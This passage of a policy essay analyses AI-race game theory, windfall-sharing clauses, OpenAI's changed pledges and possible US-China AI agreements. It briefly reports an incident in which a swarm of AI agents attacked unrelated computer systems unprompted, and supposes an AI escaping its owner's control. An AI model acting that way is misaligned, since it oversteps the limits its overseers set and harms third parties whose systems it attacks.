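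| Lead | Leader's utility with no clause | Leader's utility with a full pledge | Smallest pledge that makes the race safe | Leader's utility with that pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 93% | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 68% | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 26% | 0.92 |
| 0.5 or more | 1.00 | 0.70 | None needed | 1.00 |

### Whether early pledges are credible

Bova and colleagues infer that early pledges are credible, because firms that would be willing to sign a clause after learning their capabilities have no reason to leave one they signed earlier. They accept that a leader might want to weaken a strong clause, but expect it to prefer the original to no clause at all.

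That holds only when the lead is narrow. A firm with a lead of 0.5 or more is already completely safe, so any pledge it dislikes at all makes it worse off. In this case, the chance that the lead exceeds x is ((2 − x) / 2)², or about 56% for x = 0.5. In more than half of all draws, therefore, the leader would rather have no clause.

A full early pledge is even harder to keep. At a donation enmity of 0.3, the leader prefers it to no clause only if its lead is below 0.35, so it would want to leave in 68% of draws. A leader that is ahead by 0.2 would rather keep the full pledge than have no clause, though it would like to cut the pledge from 100% to 68%. The rival would lose by the cut and can refuse it, knowing that the leader would be much worse off without a clause.

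The comparison between early and late clauses also depends on how one counts safe leaders. Bova and colleagues average the late limit over all possible leads, which gives about 0.59 here and seems better than the early limit of 0.42. But the formula sets the limit at 0.5 whenever the leader is already safe. Such a leader would refuse any pledge it disliked, and if those draws count as 0 for that reason, the average falls to about 0.31.

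The clause keeps most of its safety benefit even if leaders can cancel it. Suppose the firms sign a full pledge, their donation enmity is 0.3, and a leader that prefers the ordinary race may cancel the clause before choosing its safety. Leaders cancel in 68% of draws, but those who do would usually have been safe anyway. The chance of disaster is about 2%, compared with 23% if nobody had signed. The good causes do much worse, because they receive nothing in those 68% of draws.

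All of this concerns the period before anyone has won. Once the winner's AI works, the danger has passed, and paying no longer makes the winner safer. If the rival expects the winner to keep the money, the prize is as large as ever and the pledge has no effect on the race. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings, but reply that firms have a strong incentive to find credible ways to commit. That incentive does not guarantee that such ways exist.

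### Races that luck can decide

In the original model, the firm with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model, with a "decisiveness" number that sets how reliably the higher score wins. A state with a score advantage of 0.2 has a 60% chance of winning when decisiveness is 2 and an 88% chance when it is 10.

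In their simulation with high enmity, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness is above about 6 and safer when it is below. Cutting corners gains a state little when luck may decide the race. As decisiveness falls, closely matched states that know each other's positions are the quickest to become more careful. As in the original model, knowing nothing is always at least as safe as having private knowledge.

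Emery-Xu and colleagues think races become more decisive as research matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the range was much narrower, and the American and British governments believed a determined effort would succeed. If AI follows this pattern, openness about capabilities would be fairly safe at first and riskier near the end, when rivals are also more likely to know who is ahead.

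The historical evidence for the model is thin. The Soviet Union publicly showed a narrow lead by launching Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States rushed to launch its own satellite four months later. In the missile race, Soviet leaders boasted without proof. The US Air Force believed that it was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues add South Africa, which hid its nuclear weapons and set off no race, and the many countries that signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty knowing they were far behind. The cases illustrate the model's four combinations of whether rivals know their positions and how large the gap is, but one case for each combination is too few to test the model. South Africa may have set off no race because it had no neighbour able to compete.

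Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Stafford and others in which a larger gap between competitors lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

### Knowledge of a rival's progress, conduct and intentions

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that must either pause work on superintelligence or race towards it with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Each state is most tempted to race when the two are known to be almost level. Moderate uncertainty about the outcome widens the range of conditions in which a pause is in both states' interest, because neither can be sure that racing would bring victory. This result comes from comparing two assumed levels of uncertainty, and it also depends on how bad the states think a catastrophe would be.

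When two firms could sign a binding contract to split 10,000 units, they had the most to gain from signing if their odds were even. Without a binding contract, closely matched rivals are the most tempted to race. An early deal between equals may therefore be easy to sign but need strong enforcement soon afterwards.

A firm may care less about who is ahead than about whether its rival has really stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms developing a technology that might destroy their industry. Either can stop for good, and beyond a certain point each would stop if the other did. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past that point, because each knows that if it stops, its rival will too. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium.

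Faster news can also do harm if the firms are unsure whether their rival is rational. With faster news, a firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first, and when trust is middling, this can eliminate an equilibrium in which both would have stopped at once. If the news is faster still, that equilibrium returns.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a second model, in which firms can slow down and speed up again while safety research catches up. In this model, mutual restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them. A longer delay before deployment lets a cheating firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond. Because firms need to watch each other to cooperate, secrecy about capabilities makes the race more dangerous here, although it made the race safer in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

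Firms also choose what to reveal. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) models a laboratory that finds evidence of a dangerous capability. A public warning helps others prepare, but it also suggests that the laboratory has made progress, so a rival may speed up.

Suppose 60% of laboratories with such evidence are at an advanced stage, and the rival will speed up only if it thinks the laboratory is at least 50% likely to be one of them. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 2 units and a less advanced one loses 1. A warning is worth 2 units to the laboratory before the cost of preparing it, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 units. In equilibrium, 10% of the advanced laboratories and 15% of the others warn, and the rival speeds up after half of the warnings. If a subsidy raises the value of a warning to 3 units, these shares rise to 15% and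 22.5%, but the advanced laboratories are still less likely to warn because they have more to lose, and the rival now speeds up after three-quarters of the warnings.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence on how people respond to falling behind. In this laboratory experiment, pairs of players chose repeatedly between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps, which increased the player's risk of a setback at the end. Among the 338 participants analysed, players were more likely to choose an unsafe move after their opponent had done so.

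The evidence about position is weaker than the title suggests. The researchers' planned tests found no effect of risk levels or of attitudes to risk, and they examined position afterwards. Being ahead significantly reduced unsafe choices in only one of their two fullest analyses, and then only after both players had chosen safe moves. For players who had just made an unsafe move, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The experiment never hid the players' positions, so it cannot show whether hiding them would have led to safer choices.

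Even rivals that agree on who is ahead may not know what the leader would do if it won. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a state on its way to a decisive advantage. That state knows whether it would use the advantage to violate another state's sovereignty, but the other state does not. The leader has to prove its good intentions, which better information about its technology would not do.

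### What the models leave out

These models mostly treat knowledge and negotiation separately. Emery-Xu and colleagues fix what each state knows at the start and leave agreements for future research. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the leader shares some technology and the laggard gives up another kind, but whether the pact works can depend on the size of the gap between them. Bova and colleagues let firms sign at two moments, but the firms can't renegotiate or choose when to sign.

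They also leave out the most realistic case, in which each firm knows its own capability but can only guess at its rival's. They note that any pledge would then be a signal of the firm's capability. A firm that offered to give away the whole prize might seem to have little hope of winning it, much as the firm that offered to drop out of its race for 30 units revealed that its project was going badly.

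The models of capability and safety also leave out self-serving judgment, which can make firms more careful but less willing to make an agreement. Suppose two equally capable firms each believe that they lead by 0.5 and that their rival knows it. Under the rule about leads, both will develop their AI with full safety, whereas firms that knew they were level would take no precautions. But each will also refuse to pledge anything, because it thinks it is already safe. If a public test then shows that they are level, they will have a strong reason to sign a late clause, and disaster will be certain if they fail to agree in time.

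## AI companies' promises to share windfalls or assist a rival

The pledge in Bova and colleagues' model comes from a real proposal, though no major AI developer seems to have signed it. OpenAI made three related promises in 2018 and 2019, when it was small and nobody knew who would lead. It promised to help a rival that came close to building advanced AI first, to limit what its investors could earn, and to keep its most advanced technology out of Microsoft's licence. It has since dropped the limit on earnings and the restriction on Microsoft, and its newest list of principles omits the promise to help a rival.

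### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI firms sign a binding contract to donate part of any extremely large profits. OpenAI helped fund the report. The amount a firm owes depends on its annual profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The rates below are illustrative and work like income tax brackets.

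| Annual profit as a share of world output | Rate on profit within the bracket | Share of all profit owed at the top of the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 18% |
| Above 10% | 50% | 47% |

O'Keefe and colleagues treat profits above 1% of world output as a windfall, and they found no firm in history that had earned that much. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of world output, so it would have owed nothing. A firm that earned $5 trillion in 2060, when the OECD expects world output to be $268 trillion, would owe about $488 billion. The small payments below the 1% mark are partly meant to give the recipients time to set up and to make it harder for the firm to argue later that it never meant the promise to be binding.

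The proposal relies on firms signing before they expect such profits. Suppose a firm in 2020 saw a 1% chance of owing $488 billion in 2060 and discounted the future at 5% a year. The promise would cost it about $0.7 billion in present terms. If it instead saw a 50% chance of owing the money the next year, the cost would be about $232 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore warn that "the clock is ticking". They argue that signing early would earn a firm goodwill, attract idealistic researchers and reduce the risk of hostile regulation long before the firm had to pay.

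Early signing also makes the promise easier to defend in law. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, allow directors to make only reasonable donations, and use the tax-deduction limit of 10% of taxable income as a rough guide. Windfall payments could exceed that, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that courts should judge the promise by its expected cost at signing. They compare it to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was valued at $100 million. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion, but that does not make the original grant excessive. By the same reasoning, directors who signed when a windfall was already likely would have a much weaker defence.

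Investors may prefer a firm that has not signed, because it can pay them more if it succeeds. The firms most willing to share would then struggle to raise money and be less likely to win the race. O'Keefe and colleagues call this a valid concern and suggest that firms donate shares instead of cash, and offer new investors preferred shares with a stronger claim on windfall profits. But any protection for new investors reduces what the clause can collect. If new shares were fully exempt and a start-up later sold 90% of itself, the clause would cover only a tenth of its profits. Bova and colleagues' version takes effect only if every firm signs, which solves the problem until a new firm enters the race.

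### What a court could do about a breach

The intended recipients of a windfall could sue and lose years before any firm was powerful enough to defy a court. This could happen under English contract law, and other common-law countries have broadly similar rules.

Suppose a firm breaks the contract by selling its most promising technology to a buyer not bound by the windfall clause, a few years before the technology produces a windfall. The charity that would have received the money sues. Courts usually award damages, which would depend on the charity's chance of receiving the money, as judged at the time of the breach. A 10% chance of receiving $488 billion would be worth about $49 billion. A judge who put the chance at 0.1% would award about $0.5 billion, and one who considered the windfall "remote speculation" would award nothing. To prove a higher figure, the charity would need technical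 secrets that the firm has a strong incentive to hide.

The court could instead order the firm to do what it promised. English courts generally refuse to do this when damages would be adequate, and they may think damages are adequate here because the clause is a promise to pay money. They also refuse if the promise was a pure gift, or if the order would force the firm to break a contract with a buyer who acted in good faith, so a sale that breaks the clause can also prevent the order.

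O'Keefe and colleagues reply that selling the technology would not help the firm, because the price would count as profit and the firm would owe a share of it under the clause. This is true if the price is large enough to be a windfall. But if the buyer pays 0.5% of world output for technology that may fail, the firm will owe less than 1% of the price.

Better drafting could help. The charity could provide a service in return, so that the promise is not a gift. The firm could promise shares, which courts are more willing to order it to hand over. A panel of experts could set the damages, although the firm would want sceptics on the panel. The contract could also record that both sides consider a windfall a serious possibility, but a court might treat the resulting damages as an excessive penalty. American law is more favourable to charities in one respect. O'Keefe and colleagues note that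 a promised donation can be binding there even if the charity has not acted in reliance on it.

Signing early causes part of the difficulty. Firms are willing to sign because a windfall seems remote, and a judge may refuse damages for the same reason.

### Giving to the public and sharing among rivals

A windfall clause gives the public some insurance against missing out on AI's profits, but does not insure the firms against losing the race. In the even race for 10,000 units, two firms with logarithmic utility each value the race at 100 units. If the winner has to give half the prize to charity, the loser still has only 1 unit, and each firm's valuation falls to 71. If the winner gives that half to the loser instead, the valuation rises to 5,000. A self-interested firm therefore needs a reason other than insurance to sign a windfall clause, such as goodwill or a safer race.

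Rivals could insure each other by exchanging shares, and even small holdings would help a great deal. If each firm owned 10% of the other, the winner would end up with about 9,000 units and the loser with about 1,000. Each firm would value that gamble at about 3,000 units.

The leading AI developers do not seem to have exchanged shares in this way. Google comes closest, since it builds its own models and also owns part of Anthropic, but Anthropic has no similar claim on Google. Some investors can profit whether OpenAI or Anthropic wins, because they have stakes in both. Microsoft, which owns 27% of OpenAI according to the Fletcher School, has also invested in Anthropic, and Amazon and Nvidia have invested in both companies. The founders and employees who decide how hard to race have most of their shares in one company, so they are much less protected if a rival wins.

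Antitrust law limits how far rivals can go in sharing profits. Two newspapers in Tucson, Arizona, pooled their profits and divided them in a fixed ratio. In 1969 the US Supreme Court upheld a ruling that this arrangement was illegal, partly because pooling gave them less reason to compete. A contract between two AI developers to split a windfall would also weaken their incentive to compete, and that might be the main reason for signing it.

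O'Keefe and colleagues warn that a public fund with large, actively managed stakes in competing AI firms could attract antitrust scrutiny. In November 2024, as part of a case about Google's search monopoly, the US Department of Justice asked a court to make Google sell its stake in Anthropic. The department dropped the request four months later.

### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

OpenAI published its Charter on artificial general intelligence (AGI) in April 2018, when it was still a nonprofit without investors. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than humans. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It therefore made a merge-and-assist commitment to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to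 building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

A contract to share a prize requires the winner to pay. Under OpenAI's promise to assist a rival, OpenAI, as the firm that is behind, would give up its own project, and the leader would owe it nothing. A leader without a close rival can be more careful, so OpenAI would gain only if it cared about the outcome for everyone.

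The Charter leaves the hardest decisions until positions are known. OpenAI would have to judge whether a competitor was close to AGI and shared its values, despite having strong incentives to conclude otherwise. It would also have to negotiate terms for helping a project that was already ahead.

In March 2026, critics argued that the trigger had been met. Whether they were right depends partly on what "success" means. If it means building AGI first, three evenly matched developers can never trigger the pledge, because each has at most a one-in-three chance. The pledge would then have no effect in a close race, when developers are most tempted to cut corners on safety. If success means building AGI at all, several rivals could qualify at once, and OpenAI would have to choose which to help. Under either definition, the rival must also be safety-conscious, and the Charter includes no test for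 that.

On 26 April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a new list of five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) does not mention giving way to a rival or assisting one. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This allows for a joint pause but does not commit OpenAI to giving way.

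Altman gives general reasons for changing course. He writes that the future is unpredictable, so OpenAI must be ready to update its positions, and that the company has far more influence than it once did. His example is GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI hesitated to release because of fears he now calls misplaced. He promises to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he does not explain why the pledge is missing. One possible reason is that he wants to keep AI out of the hands of a few companies, and a merger of two leading developers would concentrate power. Desmarais's *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* quotes a related post in which Altman compares AGI to a "ring of power" that nobody should hold.

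### Whether the Charter still stands

OpenAI has not withdrawn the Charter, although Desmarais reports the omission as the end of the pledge. The full text, including the pledge, was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. OpenAI also made commitments about the Charter to two state governments in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

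OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) requires the new company to publish the Charter, which the memorandum describes as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. The memorandum ends only if both parties agree in writing. Delaware similarly consented on the condition that the company use the Charter's principles (Delaware News, 2025).

These commitments have gaps. California's wording requires the company to publish the Charter but does not separately require it to keep each promise. The company must give the state 21 days' notice before changing its mission, but the memorandum does not require notice for changes to the Charter. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group critical of the restructuring, calls the Charter's survival an important concession. It adds that the pledge would legally bind the company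 only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it is not.

The Charter therefore still formally stands, but it is unclear whether OpenAI would act on the pledge. In its June 2026 public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) said that Altman's five principles guide its work. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked the company to confirm that it still holds to the pledge and to describe how it would carry it out.

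The decision might depend on whether stopping counts as a safety matter. The company's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security questions, but OpenAI has not publicly explained how broadly it interprets those terms. The nonprofit that controls the company could also intervene, but nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the critics' review *OpenAI Report Card*.

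### Profit caps and the Microsoft clause

When OpenAI began taking investors' money in 2019, it capped their returns. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would receive anything above the caps. This worked much like a windfall clause, except that it was part of the company's ownership structure from the start.

The 2025 restructuring removed the caps. In exchange, the nonprofit received 26% of the company, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Whether this was a good trade depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. Suppose the caps had let investors take $1 trillion in total, and ignore the warrant and the nonprofit's small earlier stake. If the company paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps and would now receive $260 billion.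 If it paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion and would now receive $2.6 trillion. The new arrangement is better for the nonprofit if total payouts are below about $1.35 trillion and worse if they are above it, so the public gave up the most where payouts are very large, which is the case the caps were meant for. OpenAI has not disclosed its actual caps in enough detail to calculate the real crossover.

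OpenAI (2025) defended the change in a letter to California's attorney general, arguing that a large shareholding would give the nonprofit more resources. Altman told employees in May 2025 that the caps had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong AGI companies. According to the Fletcher School, the main aim was to attract private investment. Five years earlier, O'Keefe and colleagues had worried about the objection that investors would prefer firms without a limit on profits.

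The agreement with Microsoft, also from 2019, gave Microsoft commercial rights to OpenAI's technology, but only until OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the parties' attempts to define when that would be. A 2023 agreement reportedly tied it to systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors. From October 2025, an independent panel of experts had to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI.

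On 27 April 2026, the day after Altman published his principles, Microsoft and OpenAI replaced the AGI trigger with fixed terms. Microsoft's licence runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of technical progress. Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer applies.

Both sides gave something up in this renegotiation. Under the old clause, OpenAI would have gained from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one, and enormous sums depended on a disputed definition. They replaced the clause with more predictable terms before anyone had declared AGI, as one would expect of parties who dislike risk. The public was not represented in the negotiation and may have lost from the changes. Not For Private Gain points out that Microsoft's original exclusion from AGI had left OpenAI free to keep AGI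 off the market if that was best for humanity.

### Pledges by other developers

Other leading developers have made broader promises. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes commitments to benefit humanity from Google DeepMind and Anthropic as well as OpenAI. These commitments do not specify when a company must share, how much or with whom, so it is hard to say when a company has broken one. In its first Public Benefit Report, Anthropic (2026) measures itself against five goals, including that everyone should share in AI's benefits. Its co-founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. This could be a very large sum, but the pledge does not bind the company or its other shareholders.

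Altman's principles give much of the responsibility for sharing the gains to governments, which he writes may need to consider new economic models so that everyone can take part. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss one such model, a public fund that would buy shares in AI companies now and pay dividends to everyone. Firms would get used to the fund while profits were still ordinary, whereas under a windfall clause they would owe almost nothing and then suddenly a great deal. But the shares would be expensive, and company boards can block unwelcome buyers.

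### Why OpenAI's promises changed

OpenAI gave up little when it made its promises, but by 2025 keeping them would have meant giving up far more. This fits the prediction that firms will be less willing to share once they expect a windfall. But OpenAI had not learned that it would win. Altman's explanation for removing the caps even suggests less certainty about the winner, because he thought the race had become more open. Desmarais reports that Anthropic's valuation reached $800 billion in April 2026, about level with OpenAI's. OpenAI had mainly learned that the prize was large and that competing for it would take a great deal of outside investment.

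The need for money may also explain why OpenAI says less about helping a rival. In 2018 it could have stopped competing without costing any shareholder a fortune. By early 2026 it was worth more than $500 billion, and much of that value would disappear if it stopped. Its directors would have a strong reason to continue even if they were sure they were behind.

Some of the changes may have little to do with the race. Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission when it restructured. A company that rewrites its mission this often may drop an old promise without deciding to break it.

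Outside pressure affected which promises survived. OpenAI's first restructuring plan, in December 2024, mentioned neither the Charter nor the pledge to assist a rival. Both remained because two attorneys general made the Charter a condition of not opposing the restructuring. No outsider had similar power over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, which the two companies could change whenever they both agreed.

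## Agreements between states before one of them leads in AI

Two attorneys general had enough power over OpenAI to keep its Charter in force. Nobody has that kind of power over the United States or China, so if the two governments agreed to share the gains from AI, they would have to enforce the agreement themselves. Forethought thinks they should try to reach one while either of them might still take the lead in AI.

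### Sharing power early or negotiating from strength

The surplus from an even race gives both governments a selfish reason to sign, and Forethought adds reasons for everyone else to want a deal. If one state controlled nearly everything, a single autocrat could impose their values on the whole world, and nobody could leave. With two powers, people could compare the systems, and groups with different moral views could trade with each other. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a shorter version of Forethought's argument, concludes of such agreements, "We make them early, or never."

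Many people in Washington would rather secure the lead first. Feith (2026), a former national security official, told a Senate committee in June that the Trump administration was right that "America must win the AI race with China". President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

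Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out a fuller version of this view in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead, partly by denying its adversaries chips, and then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they stopped competing. His position in late 2026 is a little different. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but wants the United States to start coordinating with China on safety now, while keeping its export controls.

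Whether a state should wait to make a deal depends on how likely it is to take the lead. Suppose the United States has a 60% chance of winning, both states have logarithmic utility, and they always split the surplus equally. A deal today would give the United States about 5,100 of the 10,000 units. If it waits until one side has a 95% chance of winning, it will get about 8,150 units as the stronger side or 1,850 as the weaker one. It has a 61% chance of being the stronger side, so it values this gamble the same as a certain 4,580 units or so. That is less than it would get today, so it should sign now. It should wait only if it thinks its chance of becoming the stronger side is above about 68%, perhaps because it expects new export controls to work.

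Some advocates of strength would reject this calculation because it ignores what China could do with its half of the prize. If they think an authoritarian government with that much power would be dangerous, they will value an even split at less than the calculation implies, and will refuse one even when the US lead is modest.

### How much of the veil is left

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company would need about six months to catch up if the United States paused alone. They are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI.

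How much a six-month lead matters depends on how predictable the race is. Suppose each country's finishing date is uncertain, with independent, normally distributed errors. The chance that the leader finishes first is then:

| Standard deviation of each finishing date | Chance that a state six months ahead finishes first |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 92% |
| 6 months | 76% |
| 12 months | 64% |
| 24 months | 57% |

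With logarithmic utility, both states would accept an even split in every row. With square-root utility, they would accept one only if the standard deviation were at least about eight months. Forecasts of when AI will automate its own research have differed by years, but much of that uncertainty affects both countries equally, and only the rest puts the winner in doubt. If the problem is harder than expected, for example, both will finish late and the leader will still be ahead.

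The gap may also matter more than it did in 2025. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps build the next generation of AI. If each advance speeds up the next, a six-month lead could come to mean a much larger difference in capability.

American officials sound confident about their country's position in AI. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the United States and China "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). In a paper on where the two countries might stand in 2028, Anthropic says America and its allies are competing from "a position of great strength", with a substantial lead in computing power.

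Chinese executives have also described this gap. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Liang Wenfeng, head of the AI company DeepSeek, who said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem but bans on advanced chips were. A Tencent vice-president made a similar complaint in 2025. Neither executive speaks for the Chinese government, which has said it wants to lead the world in AI by 2030.

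The people most determined to keep the American lead also warn that it could disappear. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would profit from the controls it recommends. Export rules were still disputed in late 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that American negotiators kept them out of the September talks with China. In December, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei was backing three bills on export rules and thought the American advantage large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

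All this suggests that the United States is the favourite in the AI race but could still lose. A deal is therefore still possible, although probably on terms that favour the United States.

### Not knowing what winning would bring

Even if everyone knew which state would finish first, they might not know what it would gain. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* disputes what it describes as a common belief among American policymakers, that whoever reaches something like AGI first wins.

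Suppose the United States is certain to finish first. It is equally likely to get 10,000 units and leave China with 1, or to get 6,000 and leave China with 4,000. With logarithmic utility, the United States would accept a guaranteed 7,746 units instead of this gamble, and China would accept 63. Together, these amounts are about 2,190 units less than the total, so both states can still gain by insuring each other. But the United States would insist on at least 77% of the total.

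Winning might also be a disaster. If a state is certain to win but sees a 10% chance that its AI will escape control and leave it with 1 unit, it values the race at only 3,981 units. It would give up a great deal to remove that danger. Sharing the prize would not help, because the danger comes from the technology. The state needs more time to make it safe, and may need its rival to slow down too.

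The two kinds of uncertainty therefore support different agreements. States that don't know who will win have a reason to share the gains, but their uncertainty fades as one of them pulls ahead. Doubt about whether anyone can control the technology is a reason to limit the pace of development, and a clear leader can have this doubt as strongly as a state that is behind.

### Enforcing a deal between great powers

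A state that could dominate the world by breaking an agreement has little to fear from sanctions or a bad reputation. Forethought suggests several other ways to hold two great powers to a deal, most of which rely on AI that does not yet exist.

Two states could agree to grow in step, so that neither becomes strong enough to abandon the agreement, and each could answer small violations with small penalties. This works only if each can see what the other is doing, no single violation is decisive, and both care enough about the future. They might also have to leave themselves open to attack, which is why the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences.

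The weak point of such an agreement is that one state can secretly grow its computing power faster than it promised. Suppose both states agree to double their computing power every year, but one secretly quadruples its own. After a year it has twice as much as its rival. If a twofold advantage is decisive, inspectors have a year to discover the cheating. If AI helps the cheating state grow sixteenfold a year instead, they have four months.

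**AI systems that bind their owners.** A government could authorize an AI system to retaliate against a violation, even when retaliating no longer served any purpose. Forethought compares this to Dead Hand, a Soviet system meant to launch a nuclear counterattack after the country's leaders were dead. An AI system, however, could match its response to the size of the violation. A government could also install a system that would damage its own side if that government broke the deal.

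The rival would still have to check that the system does what its owner claims, and secrecy would again make that difficult. The owner would also have to trust the system. Amodei describes an incident in 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, without anyone asking them to. Given this incident, a government would be reckless to give similar agents control of its weapons.

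The two states could jointly build an impartial military force, controlled by AI and strong enough to punish either of them. One side might capture it, but Forethought replies that the states would design the controlling AI together and could, in principle, make it tamper-proof and easy to verify. In a milder version, the states would merge some of their functions until each depended on the other, as the members of the European Union did with trade policy and, for many of them, currency. They might develop frontier AI jointly, but each would then have to be sure that the other had no separate project of its own.

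Forethought is "more hopeful than not" that some mixture of these methods could work, but admits that they might seem too strange to officials. Timing is also a difficulty, because states have the most to gain from signing before anyone knows who will win, but the AI that would enforce the deal may arrive only when the race is nearly over. If they sign early, they have to rely at first on inspectors, satellites and whatever damage they can already do to each other.

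### Sharing technology with the laggard

A leader may be able to persuade a laggard to restrain its research even without a veil of ignorance. In Stafford and Trager's 2022 model, both sides know who is ahead, and the laggard gives up the most dangerous research in return for some of the leader's discoveries.

Money would not work as well as shared technology. If the leader pays the laggard every year, it will stop once it is so far ahead that the laggard can no longer catch up. The laggard can foresee this and will refuse the deal. If the leader pays everything at the start, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. Stafford and Trager find that these technology-sharing bargains can survive even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

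In the model, a wider gap can make a race either easier or harder to avoid. If small advances in AI bring little benefit, the leader can persuade the laggard not to compete, provided the laggard is far enough behind. If small advances are worth more and the final prize is large, the two can avoid a race only when the laggard is close enough to force the leader to bargain. Export controls that widen the gap might therefore discourage China from racing, or they might remove the American government's reason to offer it anything. Judging which is more likely requires an estimate of how valuable the small advances are.

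Stafford and Trager use the Non-Proliferation Treaty as their precedent. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power in return for not building a bomb. About 40 countries could build one, but only nine have. Alliances explain part of this gap, and critics say that civilian help has also spread weapons technology. Civilian and dangerous uses are even harder to separate in AI, since the same model may write software and assist a cyberattack.

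### A treaty to halt the race

Scher and colleagues go further and propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. Their draft would ban any training run that takes more than 10^24 arithmetic operations in total, which is less than DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring.

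Governments would also track AI chips and ban groups of more than 16 top-end chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored sites. Sixteen such chips running at half speed would take about two years to reach 10^24 operations. Because better algorithms could make small training runs dangerous, the treaty would restrict some research as well.

The draft offers members continued use of existing AI, and might offer reluctant countries security or access to AI infrastructure to persuade them to join. It does not divide any prize between the two powers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", and that the political will for it does not exist. They argue that it would be dangerous for anyone to win, so a leading country that shared their fears would have as much reason to sign as a country that was behind, but a leading country that expected to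 control its AI would see only what it was giving up.

They too want governments to prepare early, but for a different reason from Forethought's. The longer governments wait, the more chips will be in circulation and the less computing power a dangerous system will need, which would make verification harder even if the two countries stayed level.

### Signing before the parties are wise enough

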